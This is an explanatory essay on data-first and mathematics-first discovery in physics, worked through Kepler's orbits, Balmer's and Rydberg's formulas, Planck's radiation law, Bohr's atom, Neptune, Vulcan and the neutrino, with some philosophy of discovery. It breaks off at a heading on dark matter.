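# Model-based and data-driven discovery in physics: adjusting models to data or extending the mathematics first

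## What are the two ways of finding new physics?

Physicists have discovered new laws and objects in two broad ways, by adjusting models to fit data and by extending the mathematics first. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked from tables of planetary positions left by the astronomer Tycho Brahe, and tried one shape after another for the orbit of Mars until an ellipse fitted. In 1928 Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and Einstein's special relativity. The equation had extra solutions that matched no known particle. In 1931 Dirac proposed that they described a new one, the anti-electron, and a year later Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays.

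In data-first discovery, Kepler's way, someone adjusts a formula or a model until it matches observations, and the match reveals the law. In mathematics-first discovery, Dirac's way, someone extends a mathematical structure that already works, asks what the new piece could mean in nature, and then tests the answer. These labels fit real people only roughly. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that Kepler called his work "celestial physics" and believed he was looking for causes, not just a way to calculate.

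### The vocabulary, from one falling ball

If you drop a ball from several heights and time each fall, you find that the distance grows with the square of the time: d = ½gt², where g is about 9.8 metres per second per second. This is a law, a regular relation between measurable quantities. Fitting means choosing the value of g that brings the curve closest to the timings. Prediction means using the law to calculate the time for an untried height, such as three seconds for 44 metres.

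The formula accurately describes how balls are observed to fall but doesn't explain why they fall this way. Physicists call such a formula a phenomenological law.

A theory is a set of general principles from which many laws follow. In Newton's theory of gravity, two masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force GMm/r², and any force equals mass times acceleration. For a ball at the Earth's surface, a distance R from the centre, this gives GMm/R² = ma. The ball's mass m cancels, leaving a = GM/R². The law of fall therefore follows from the theory, but g decreases with height. At 400 kilometres it is more than a tenth smaller, while over the height of a tower the change is too small to notice by timing falling balls. Predicting outside the range of the data is called extrapolation, and there a fitted formula and a theory tend to give different predictions. *The Physicists’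 Philosophy of Physics* (2024) lists the slow turning of Foucault's pendulum, the tides and the air in tornadoes among the other things that the same few principles cover.

The m cancels only because the mass that gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists a push. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two are equal. By Einstein's time, Loránd Eötvös's experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, according to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind.

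The calculation also used a model, which is a simplified picture of one particular system. This model treated the Earth as a perfect sphere and the ball as a point, and it left out the air. The calculation contained a free parameter too, a number that the theory does not determine and that someone has to measure. Here it is G, the strength of gravity.

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. For example, a dropped ball takes just as long to fall if you turn the whole apparatus to face east instead of north, or repeat the drop next Tuesday. Physicists who start from the mathematics often use symmetries because they can require one in advance, which rules out most of the equations they might otherwise write down.

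### Where the data come in

Both ways of working use data. What differs is when, and there are four points at which data can enter:

1. Posing the problem. A measurement that nobody can explain may start the search.
2. Suggesting the form of the theory. The timings of the ball suggest a square and not a cube.
3. Fixing the parameters. Someone has to measure G.
4. Testing the finished theory.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, arose from a theoretical problem rather than an awkward measurement. *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene* (2025), a critical reading of the historian Jürgen Renn, traces the problem to a conflict between two theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity has no universal "now" in which it could do so. Both theories rested on plenty of data, so observation contributed to the problem indirectly.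 Physicists set the one constant in the final equations by requiring the theory to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak, so its value depends on the measured gravitational constant, G. The tests were the orbit of Mercury, whose small irregularity astronomers already knew, and the bending of starlight by the Sun, which Arthur Eddington measured only after Einstein had published.

The two ways differ in where the form of the theory comes from. In data-first discovery, observations suggest the form, whereas in mathematics-first discovery, physicists take it from an existing mathematical structure and the new observations come afterwards. How far general relativity counts as mathematics-first is a historical question, and the record is less clear-cut than the popular story.

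How strongly data support a theory also depends on whether they were used to build it. A formula with enough adjustable numbers will pass close to any ten points used to fit it, so a close fit to those ten is weak evidence for the formula. An eleventh point, kept out of the fitting, is a real test. It can be an old measurement, as long as it wasn't used to build the theory.

The usual names for the two ways, "data-driven" and "model-based", are confusing because their meanings vary. Engineers call a method model-based if it simulates accepted equations, such as those for air flowing over a wing. Shalyt and colleagues describe a similar approach in machine learning, physics-informed neural networks, which build known equations into the training of the network and so depend on someone having already found them. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in scientific discovery* instead uses "model-driven"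 for systems that generate cause-and-effect models from data. Its examples include symbolic regression, a computer search for an explicit formula that fits a data set, which is data-first by the definitions above. Mathematics-first discovery, a narrower term than any of these, means extending the mathematics of a theory before the data require it.

### How anyone gets from facts to a theory

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word abduction, sorted reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case: dropped balls accelerate at 9.8, this is a dropped ball, so it will too. If the premises are true the conclusion has to be. Induction generalises from many cases to the rule. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. Suppose a physicist wakes in a windowless box, lets go of a hammer and a coin, and sees them reach the floor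 together. Perhaps the box is standing on a planet. Perhaps it is in empty space and something is hauling it upwards. Either guess would explain the observation, and neither follows from it. (Einstein imagined a physicist in much this position. He concluded that since nobody inside could tell the difference, gravity and acceleration must be locally the same thing, which at last gave a reason for those two equal masses.)

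Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of inference that introduces a new idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his scheme: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. The scheme therefore explains why an idea is worth pursuing, but not how anyone came up with it.

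The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* follows the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani in splitting abduction into two kinds, which helps somewhat here. A doctor who picks the most likely illness from a list of known ones is doing selective abduction, while a researcher who first describes a new disease is doing creative abduction. Choosing the best of several familiar curves seems selective and proposing a particle that nobody has seen seems creative, though the encyclopedia leaves open whether there is a sharp line between the two.

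On 7 May 1952 Einstein wrote to Maurice Solovine, his old friend and French translator, and sketched how theories relate to experience. In the sketch, E stands for immediate experiences, A for the axioms of a theory, and S for the particular statements that one deduces logically from the axioms. Einstein wrote in *Letters to Solovine* that there is "no logical route" from E to A, only an intuitive connection. One then checks the statements S against experience. He did not think this step was purely logical either, since someone has to decide which experiences a word like "dog" covers. Zahavy calls the step from E to A the jump, and in Peirce's terms it is abduction.

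Someone working like Dirac starts at the top of this diagram, with existing axioms. The physicist changes or enlarges them, deduces new statements, and only then compares those statements with E. Two theories that cannot both be right, or an unexpected solution, can take the place of Peirce's surprising fact. Einstein came to prefer this approach. In May 1953 he complained to Solovine that theories developed gradually around observations had produced "an intolerable accumulation of independent suppositions". In the same letter he admitted that he was not sure his own latest field theory had any physical truth, and that perhaps no one would ever be able to tell.

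Many philosophers of the last century would have called this inquiry irrelevant. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, credits Hans Reichenbach with coining the distinction, in 1938, between the context of discovery, which is how a theory actually came about, and the context of justification, which is the case for believing it. Karl Popper drew the distinction more sharply, holding that how an idea occurs to someone is a question for psychology and that logic applies only once there is an idea to test. On this view, a law that came to someone in a dream faces the same tests as one that took twenty years of calculation.

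The view that a theory should be judged by its consequences, however it was found, is reasonable but incomplete. It helps keep us from favoring a theory because the story of its discovery is appealing, but it was not always the common view. Newton held that propositions drawn from the phenomena were more secure than ones supported only by their consequences, while his contemporary Christiaan Huygens emphasized checking the consequences. A theory's history still matters for two practical reasons. Only the history shows which data were used to build the theory and are therefore weak tests of it. Anyone who wants to find the next law, or build a machine that finds it, also needs to know what sort of search has worked.

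### What people disagree about

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the idea that physicists are "merely noticing patterns". In a 1994 passage that Zahavy quotes, he argues that there was no observational need for Einstein's theory when it appeared, and that Einstein was "uncovering profound mathematical structure" already present in the world. A historian can check the first claim, but it is hard to see what would settle the second, which is about what the world is like. Someone can accept the first and still reject the second. Einstein himself leaned toward the second claim. He told Solovine in March 1952 that the order in Newton's theory was nothing like the alphabetical ordering of words, which people impose for convenience, because the theory's success required the world itself to be highly ordered.

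The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber holds nearly the opposite view of discovery. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that physicists are looking for a short program that reproduces their observations, and that a discovery is an unusually large reduction in its length. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) measures this length by adding the bits needed to write down the predictor to the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose the times of a thousand falls from known heights take 20 bits each, or 20,000 in all. The law of fall might take 200 bits to state and each correction 5, for a total of 5,200. A program that stores all the timings gains nothing, because its own length counts.

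The two views collide over general relativity. Schmidhuber treats it as one more gain in compression, because it accounted compactly for many known deviations from Newton. Zahavy counts only one known deviation, Mercury's, and notes that astronomers had put it down to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. If saving bits were the whole aim, adding a planet would have looked far cheaper than rebuilding space and time. Zahavy also considers the obvious reply, that Einstein was compressing ideas and not data, since he merged gravity with inertia. His answer is that the simplicity showed only at the end, after years of abandoned and needlessly complicated equations. (He goes on to argue that language models cannot make the jump at all.)

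Schmidhuber has a partial answer. The learner in his theory can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, so it can take a long detour if it expects to gain in the end. But the theory doesn't explain how the learner forms that expectation, and Schmidhuber says that his framework specifies the goal and leaves the method open. Compression therefore seems to explain well why a finished theory is better than its rival, but to explain much less about how anyone knew which direction to pursue.

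Others doubt that there are two separate ways. For Peirce, abduction, deduction and induction were successive stages of a single inquiry, in which scientists guess, work out the consequences and check them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Victorian philosopher William Whewell thought scientists go back and forth between clarifying the facts and clarifying the idea that connects them. Shalyt and colleagues draw the growth of theory as a tree, in which each extension either survives its tests and becomes part of the trunk or ends as a stump. On this view, Kepler and Dirac were working at different stages of the same process.

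The two approaches probably do form a cycle, but almost any episode in the history of science will fit a cycle if one can choose where it starts. A historian could still check one consequence. If mathematics-first work is a later stage of the cycle, its successes should start from mathematics that observation had already shaped, and extensions that start anywhere else should mostly fail.

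## How does fitting a formula to data lead to new physics?

Kepler is the standard example of discovery that starts from data. He did analyze Tycho's observations at length, and Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* counts his laws among the products of "marathon data-crunching sessions". But he used the observations mostly to rule out curves, and the curves he tried came largely from his ideas about what makes a planet move. The standard account, in which he tried curves until one fitted, leaves out the role of these ideas.

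### Kepler and the eight arcminutes

Kepler began work on Mars in 1600 as one of Tycho's assistants. Tycho's positions were accurate to about two arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty across.) Ptolemy, whose methods astronomers had followed for some 1,400 years, had aimed for an accuracy of ten arcminutes.

At first Kepler stayed close to Ptolemy. He had Mars move on a circle with the Sun a little to one side of the centre. On the other side was the equant, a point from which the planet seems to turn at a constant rate. Ptolemy had always put the centre midway between the two. The circle and the equant came from earlier theory, and the positions of Mars were data. Kepler added the guess that the centre need not be midway, so he used the observations to determine its position.

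Kepler worked with oppositions, the moments when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, because Mars then lies in the same direction from both. The model had four unknown numbers, so he needed four oppositions. No direct method of solution existed, so he went through at least seventy rounds of trial and error. He then tested the model on eight oppositions he had not used to fit it. According to Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), the average error was under one arcminute and the largest was just over two.

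The model passed a test on eight directions kept out of the fitting, but it was still false, because its distances were wrong and directions alone could not test them. Kepler could also triangulate the distance from the Sun to Mars, and the results put the centre of the orbit close to the midpoint between the Sun and the equant, whereas his fit had put it six-tenths of the way from the Sun to the equant. His arithmetic was not to blame, since a modern refit in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) gives a ratio of 5 to 3, close to his. When he moved the centre to the midpoint, the directions were wrong by up to eight arcminutes, an error Ptolemy would have accepted. Kepler trusted Tycho's instruments and concluded that he had to abandon the circle, the equant or both. He later wrote that these eight minutes alone had led to a complete reform of astronomy.

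### The force from the Sun

Kepler had believed since his student days that the Sun drives the planets round, and that its effect weakens with distance. A planet should therefore speed up as it comes closer to the Sun. Astronomers' models already had the other planets doing something like this, but had the Earth moving at a constant speed around the centre of its circle. Kepler thought this unreasonable and looked for evidence against it. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, so he compared observations made that far apart, when Mars was in the same place but the Earth was not. This let him use Mars as a fixed marker to map the Earth's orbit. He found that the Sun was only about half as far from the centre of that orbit as Tycho had placed it.

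Most of the accuracy came from correcting the Earth's position. We watch Mars from the Earth, so a mistake about the Earth's position becomes a mistake about Mars. Gingerich (2011), in *Kepler and the laws of nature*, credits this correction, not the ellipse, with improving the predictions by a factor of ten.

Kepler guessed that a planet's speed varies inversely with its distance from the Sun. To calculate with this rule he had to add up hundreds of distances by hand, so as a shortcut he assumed that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The shortcut, now called his second law, is exactly right. The rule it was meant to approximate holds only at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit.

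Once Kepler had the area rule, he could test shapes for Mars's orbit. A circle put Mars about eight arcminutes ahead of its true position one eighth of the way round, and eight behind at three eighths, so the orbit had to be narrower than a circle. He next tried an oval, made by moving Mars around a small circle that was itself carried round a large one. Holder (2011), in *Kepler's Differential Equations*, points out that this construction has no free parameter. The oval's errors were also about eight arcminutes, but in the opposite direction.

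If the circle and the oval err by equal amounts in opposite directions, the true orbit should lie halfway between them. The eccentricity e is the distance from the Sun to the orbit's centre as a fraction of the orbit's radius, and for Mars it is about 0.0926. The oval is narrower than the circle by e², or 858 parts in 100,000, so the true orbit should be narrower by half that, or 429 parts. An ellipse with eccentricity e and the Sun at one focus is narrower by almost exactly this amount.

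Other curves of the same width would have fit Tycho's observations nearly as well as the ellipse. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) describes one, a "puffy-cheeked" orbit, that agreed with them as closely as anyone could check. Kepler rejected it because of a mistake in his own calculation. He settled on the ellipse because of a physical mechanism. He supposed that the Sun's magnetism alternately attracts and repels a planet, moving it in and out as it orbits, and he convinced himself that this motion could produce only an ellipse. He then compared the ellipse with 28 of Tycho's observations and found an average error of under three arcminutes.

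Historians have come to see Kepler's physics as essential. William Donahue, who translated Kepler's book into English, found the triangulated distances too imprecise to give the orbit's shape, and concluded that Kepler used them "only as a guide to his theorizing" (quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery). Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, goes further and argues that Kepler reasoned physically from the start. Kepler wrote the book as if he had turned to physics only after honest failures with the old methods, because he knew that other astronomers thought physics had no place in their subject. He also insisted on physics because his friend David Fabricius had built a theory from the old uniform circular motions, and its orbit hardly differed from Kepler's ellipse. Kepler attacked the theory viciously and broke off their correspondence.

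Kepler wrongly thought that a planet left alone would stop, so something had to keep pushing it. His belief in a force from the Sun still led him to correct the Earth's orbit, and it narrowed down the shapes worth trying. He tested each shape against Tycho's measurements and rejected most of them. By the definition used here this is data-first discovery, because Kepler chose the law by its match with observation, even though the idea for it did not come from the data.

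His third law is closer to the popular picture. In 1619 he published the rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to go round. The cube of the first number is 3.54, and so is the square of the second. Kepler had tried to get this relation from his solar force in 1596 and had published a wrong formula. (In the late 1970s a computer program called BACON recovered the right one from columns of periods and distances.)

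### Balmer's four numbers

Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, had no physical theory to guide him when he looked for a pattern in the wavelengths of hydrogen. Glowing hydrogen gas emits light at a few sharp wavelengths. Anders Ångström had carefully measured the four visible ones, in the unit now named after him (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). In 1871 George Stoney noticed that three of them were in whole-number proportions, like the overtones of a string. The fourth did not fit, and he gave up.

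Balmer dropped the overtones and kept the faith in whole numbers. He never explained how he got his formula. Redžić (2024), in *A path to Balmer's formula*, does not try to recover his actual reasoning, but derives the formula in the same spirit, by looking for the simplest fractions. Write each wavelength as one common number times a simple fraction. The fractions come out as 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. Now 9/5 is 9/(9 − 4) and 25/21 is 25/(25 − 4), which suggests a pattern in squares. Multiply the top and bottom of 4/3 by four and you get 16/12, or 16/(16 − 4). The same trick turns 9/8 into 36/32, or 36/(36 − 4). So

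λ = 3645.6 Å × m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6.

Balmer worked from measured wavelengths and guessed that a simple formula would fit them. The only prior theory, an analogy with music, had already failed. His formula has one free parameter, 3645.6 Å, and can be checked line by line against the measurements he listed, which the web page *Balmer's formula* reproduces. The first four values are Ångström's, and the last two are H. W. Vogel's.

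| m | m²/(m² − 4) | Formula (Å) | Measured (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.00 | 4340.10 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 4101.30 | 4101.2 |
| 7 | 49/45 | 3969.65 | 3969 |
| 10 | 100/96 | 3797.50 | 3795 |

Balmer calculated the line for m = 7 without knowing that anyone had seen it. A colleague at Basel, Eduard Hagenbach, then told him that astronomers had already found it, along with several more. According to a history quoted in Il Saggiatore's *magic numbers of quantum* (2011), Balmer went on to show that the formula fits all twelve hydrogen lines known at the time.

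Balmer's formula fits the ultraviolet lines less well. At m = 10 it differs from Vogel's measurement by 2.5 Å, about 25 times the worst error among the four visible lines. The fault was in the measurements. Calculating with the modern value of the constant, and allowing for the slight shortening of wavelengths in air, gives about 3797.9 Å for this line, much closer to Balmer's figure than to Vogel's. The formula, fitted to four good measurements, was more accurate than the next measurements anyone made.

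Balmer also guessed at a more general law, by replacing the 4 (which is 2²) with the square of any whole number n. The guess was natural and it was wrong. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg found the right generalisation, which is easiest to see if you turn Balmer's formula upside down:

1/λ = R × (1/2² − 1/m²), where R = 4/(3645.6 Å), or about 10.97 million per metre.

Replacing the 2 with any whole number n smaller than m gives Rydberg's formula. It agrees with Balmer's generalisation on every line that Balmer knew, but for n = 3 and m = 4, Balmer's gives 8,333 Å and Rydberg's gives 18,749 Å. In 1908 Friedrich Paschen observed the n = 3 series in the infrared, where Rydberg's formula puts it. Physicists found further series in 1922, 1924 and 1953 (*Calculus and applications*, 2024). When Balmer died in 1898, nobody, including Rydberg, knew why the formula worked.

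### Planck joins two formulas

The missing idea came from fitting another formula to data. The light from a small hole in a hot oven has a spectrum that depends only on the oven's temperature, whatever its walls are made of. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for this spectrum that agreed with the measurements available at the time. Max Planck then spent several years trying to derive Wien's formula from the theory of heat, and according to *The Ultraviolet myth* (2024), he claimed success in the last of five papers.

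In 1900 two teams in Berlin extended the measurements to much longer wavelengths, where Wien's formula failed. At 50 micrometres and 1,500 °C, it gives only about 15 per cent of the radiation that the correct formula gives. On 7 October Heinrich Rubens, one of the experimenters, visited Planck and told him that at long wavelengths the energy was proportional to the temperature.

Planck pictured the walls of the oven as a collection of tiny oscillators that absorb and emit radiation. Let U be the average energy of an oscillator at some frequency, S its entropy and T the temperature. The theory of heat requires that 1/T equal dS/dU, the rate at which entropy grows with energy. Planck asked how this rate itself changes as U increases. If Wien is right, the change is proportional to −1/U. If Rubens's proportionality holds, it is proportional to −1/U². Planck wrote down about the simplest expression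 that behaves like Wien's at low energy and like Rubens's at high energy:

d²S/dU² = −a/[U(U + b)].

When U is much smaller than b, the bracket is nearly bU. When U is much larger, it is nearly U². One integration gives 1/T = (a/b) ln(1 + b/U), and rearranging gives

U = b/(e^(b/aT) − 1).

To agree with an earlier and sounder result of Wien's, b must be proportional to the frequency ν. So b = hν, and the formula has two constants to be fixed by measurement, h and a. According to *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck*, Planck had the formula the same evening and sent it to Rubens on a postcard, but *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) reports that he shut himself away for a few days. He presented the formula, which fitted the data superbly, on 19 October and recommended it to the meeting mainly because it was nearly as simple as Wien's formula.

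Planck's formula combined existing thermodynamic theory with data from the two ends of the spectrum, and he guessed how to join them. The formula did not involve quanta. *Evolution of quasi-history in a Physics Textbook* (2013) dates the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" to 1911, after Planck proposed his formula, although textbooks often say he was rescuing physics from this catastrophe, the infinite energy that classical theory implies at short wavelengths.

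### What the derivation added

Planck now had a formula that worked and no reason for it to work. Eight weeks later, on 14 December, he offered one. He borrowed a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had related the entropy of a gas to the number of ways its molecules can share out their energy. To count the ways, Planck had to divide the energy into finite portions, each of size ε. If two oscillators share three portions, for example, there are four ways to do it: three and none, two and one, one and two, none and three. For very many oscillators the counting leads to

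1/T = (k/ε) ln(1 + ε/U),

where k is the constant in Boltzmann's relation between entropy and the number of ways. This is the October equation with k for a and ε for b. Since b was hν, the portions must be hν as well.

Normally one would shrink the portions at the end of such a calculation until they no longer mattered. But as ε shrinks to zero here, U becomes kT at every frequency, which is true only at long wavelengths and adds up to infinite energy in the oven. The portions therefore had to keep a finite size.

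The derivation gave the two constants a meaning without changing the curve or improving its fit. In October, h and a were numbers chosen to make the curve pass through the data points. In December, a turned out to be a constant from the statistics of gases, and h became the size of an energy portion divided by its frequency, a claim about nature that could be tested in experiments that have nothing to do with ovens.

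Planck's derivation itself supplied rather little evidence at first, because he knew the answer he needed and had already derived Wien's formula, which was false. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* finds little immediate reaction to Planck's law in the literature and calls the introduction of the energy portions ε "somewhat arbitrary". In 1906, Einstein was the first to take these portions fully seriously in deriving the law. The strong evidence came when h began to appear elsewhere.

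### Bohr's atom

By 1911 Ernest Rutherford had shown that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus. Under classical physics, an electron circling the nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall in, within about fifty trillionths of a second according to *Symmetries and the fundamental forces of Nature II* (2015). In his 1913 model of hydrogen, Niels Bohr kept the circular orbits and electrical attraction of earlier theory and added two assumptions that had no justification in classical physics. The first was that the electron can occupy only orbits in which its mass times its speed times the orbit's radius equals a whole number n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. The second was that the electron radiates only when it drops from one such orbit to another, giving out light of frequency ν with energy hν.

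The rest is short. Let M be the electron's mass, v its speed, r the radius and e its charge (in units that keep the force law simple). The attraction has to supply the force that keeps it circling, so e²/r² = Mv²/r, and its total energy is −e²/2r. Putting in Mvr = nh/2π gives r = n²h²/(4π²Me²). The energy of orbit n is therefore −(2π²Me⁴/h²)/n², which is about −13.6/n² electronvolts. When an electron drops from orbit m to orbit n, the light carries off the difference:

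1/λ = (2π²Me⁴/ch³) × (1/n² − 1/m²), where c is the speed of light.

This is Rydberg's formula. An electron that drops from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases 1.89 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of about 6,560 Å, Balmer's red line. The 2 in Balmer's fractions is the number of the orbit where the electron lands. R, which physicists previously had to measure from spectra, can now be calculated from the charge and mass of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's h.

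### What the cases share, and whether the formulas were needed

Each of these formulas has very few free parameters. Balmer's has one, Planck's has two, and an ellipse of known position needs two for its shape and size. Each also depended on unusually precise data. Kepler, working from a faulty table, proposed a wrong formula for the bending of light in glass and water. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography notes that it matched the table just as well as the correct law would have. Wien's formula shows a related danger, since it was accurate across the range that had been measured but not beyond it.

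The time between a formula and its explanation has varied widely. Newton's *Principia* came 78 years after Kepler's ellipse, and Bohr's atom came 28 years after Balmer's paper. Planck derived his formula only eight weeks after proposing it, probably because he knew from the theory he was already using what kind of quantity to look for, but no one accepted what the derivation implied until 1906.

We can't know whether the later theories would have come without the formulas, but we can ask what each theorist used. Newton used Kepler's third law. A planet on a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T², and the third law makes T² proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Gingerich describes this as one way Newton could show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The ellipse mattered less as a starting point. Newton had probably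 never read Kepler's major books, and in 1686 he wrote to Edmond Halley that Kepler "guest right at the Ellipsis", implying that Newton himself had proved it. Newton also showed that the third law is only approximate, because the period depends on the planet's mass as well as the Sun's.

Bohr is a harder case because Balmer's formula did not prompt his theory of the atom. He always said that he had not known the formula until his theory was well under way, and the documents in *Early Atomic Models* (2012) support this. In January 1913 he told Rutherford that his work did not deal with spectral frequencies, and in February he sent a colleague a list of the ideas behind his calculations that did not include spectra. His March draft contains the complete derivation of the formula. Within a few weeks of his taking it up, the formula had supplied the result that convinced other people of his theory.

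Planck depended on his formula the most. In December 1900 he was working backwards from an expression he already knew to be right, and he had to divide energy into portions to reach it. His previous attempt at a derivation, made before the long-wavelength measurements came in, had led him to the wrong law.

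## When data contradict a theory, is it better to add to the theory or to replace it?

When the long-wavelength measurements of 1900 contradicted Wien's formula, Planck could drop it easily, because it was four years old and little depended on it. The choice is harder when the theory has worked for a century. If physicists trust the measurement, they can keep the laws and either adjust a parameter, such as a planet's poorly measured mass, or add something unseen, such as another planet. They can also change the laws. Each of these changes can often remove the disagreement, so fitting the anomaly is weak evidence that a change is correct.

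### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades astronomers could not fit a single orbit to its whole path. Even after they allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, the planet ran ahead of its calculated place until about 1822 and then fell behind. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard blamed the oldest sightings, discarded them and fitted an orbit to the rest, but within a few years the planet had deviated from that orbit too. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that gravity might not follow Newton's inverse-square law exactly at such a great distance.

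Urbain Le Verrier in Paris kept Newton's law and assumed an undiscovered planet. Astronomers usually calculated how a planet of known mass and orbit disturbed its neighbours, but Le Verrier had to work backwards from the disturbances to the mass and orbit. To reduce the unknowns, he began with a guess at the planet's distance, taken from a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets.

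Le Verrier presented his final predicted position for Neptune to the French Academy on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle searched on 23 September, the night the letter arrived. According to Scientific American, the Berlin observers had better star maps than the British, and Galle's student Heinrich d'Arrest checked each star against the map until he found one that was missing from it. The search took less than an hour, according to the American Physical Society. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude, as seen from the Sun, of about 326.5 degrees for the start of 1847, and the observations gave about 327.4.

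The direction was right, but much of the rest was wrong. Le Verrier's planet was 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and Neptune is 30 times as far. His planet was also about twice as heavy as the real one, so the errors in mass and distance partly cancelled. The calculated orbit soon parted from the true one, and ESA's *23 September* (2004) notes that astronomers searching a few years earlier or later would not have found the planet near the predicted place. (John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in Cambridge, and historians still argue about how accurate it was.)

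### Vulcan

Le Verrier next turned to Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly rotates, so the point closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward. Measured from the Earth, it moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 532. The remaining 43 had no explanation. Le Verrier calculated this remainder as 38 in 1859, and Simon Newcomb corrected it to 43 in 1882. The discrepancy is only about a fortieth of the full Moon's width per century, but the observations were good enough to show it.

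Le Verrier first tried changing a parameter, the mass of Venus. Increasing it by about a tenth would have removed the discrepancy in Mercury's motion, but it would also have disturbed the Earth's motion enough that astronomers would have noticed. He therefore proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. A single planet heavy enough to explain the discrepancy should already have been seen during eclipses, so he favoured a swarm of small bodies.

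Later that year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and worked out an orbit of just under twenty days. The supposed planet was soon named Vulcan, although Le Verrier estimated that it was too small to account for more than a fraction of the anomaly. He predicted when it would cross the Sun again, but astronomers who watched on the most promising date, in March 1877, saw nothing. Two observers reported strange objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody confirmed them, and by 1908 eclipse photographs had ruled out a body of the required size.

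Others tried changing the law of gravity instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall considered what would happen if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2 + δ rather than 2. A planet's perihelion would then advance by πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds a century requires δ = 0.00000016. The same δ would move the closest point of the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century. Ernest Brown's more exact calculation of the Moon's motion, finished in 1903, agreed with observation too closely to allow this. Hall's δ had been chosen to fit Mercury's orbit, and it failed its first independent test. Changing the law still turned out to be right. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity gave the 43 arcseconds with no extra matter.

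### The neutrino

The next case had the opposite outcome, and this time Niels Bohr wanted to change the laws. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus turns into a different one and emits an electron. Every decay of the same kind releases the same energy. If only two bodies fly apart, conservation of energy and momentum fixes each one's share, so all the electrons should have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that they have a continuous range of energies.

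Perhaps the electrons all started with the full amount and lost some on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by sealing a radioactive source, a form of bismuth, inside a device that caught all the heat. If the electrons were losing energy to their surroundings, each decay should have deposited the full 1.05 million electronvolts. They measured about 0.35 million per decay, roughly the average energy of the electrons. The other two thirds went undetected.

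Bohr proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many decays, not in each one. Wolfgang Pauli disliked this idea. On 4 December 1930 he wrote to a meeting of physicists in Tübingen suggesting, as a desperate remedy, that a light, electrically neutral particle leaves with the electron and carries off the missing energy.

Both ideas explained the missing heat, but they made different predictions about the fastest electrons. If Pauli was right, an electron could carry any amount of energy up to the total released, so the spectrum would end sharply at that value. If energy was conserved only on average, as Bohr proposed, an electron could occasionally exceed that limit. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott compared two chains of decays that start from the same nucleus and end at the same nucleus. The total energies released along the two chains matched when they used the maximum electron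 energy for each beta decay, but not when they used the average. The sharp upper limit was therefore the energy released in the decay. In 1934 Enrico Fermi built Pauli's particle, by then called the neutrino, into a theory that gave the shape of the whole spectrum. Bohr gave up his proposal in 1936.

Finding the particle itself took longer. Physicists calculated in 1934 that a neutrino could pass through an enormous thickness of matter without hitting anything, and Pauli feared he had invented something undetectable. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) in 1956 beside a nuclear reactor, which produces them in vast numbers. They looked for the two flashes of radiation, a few millionths of a second apart, that result when an antineutrino strikes a proton and makes a positron and a neutron.

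### Dark matter or different gravity

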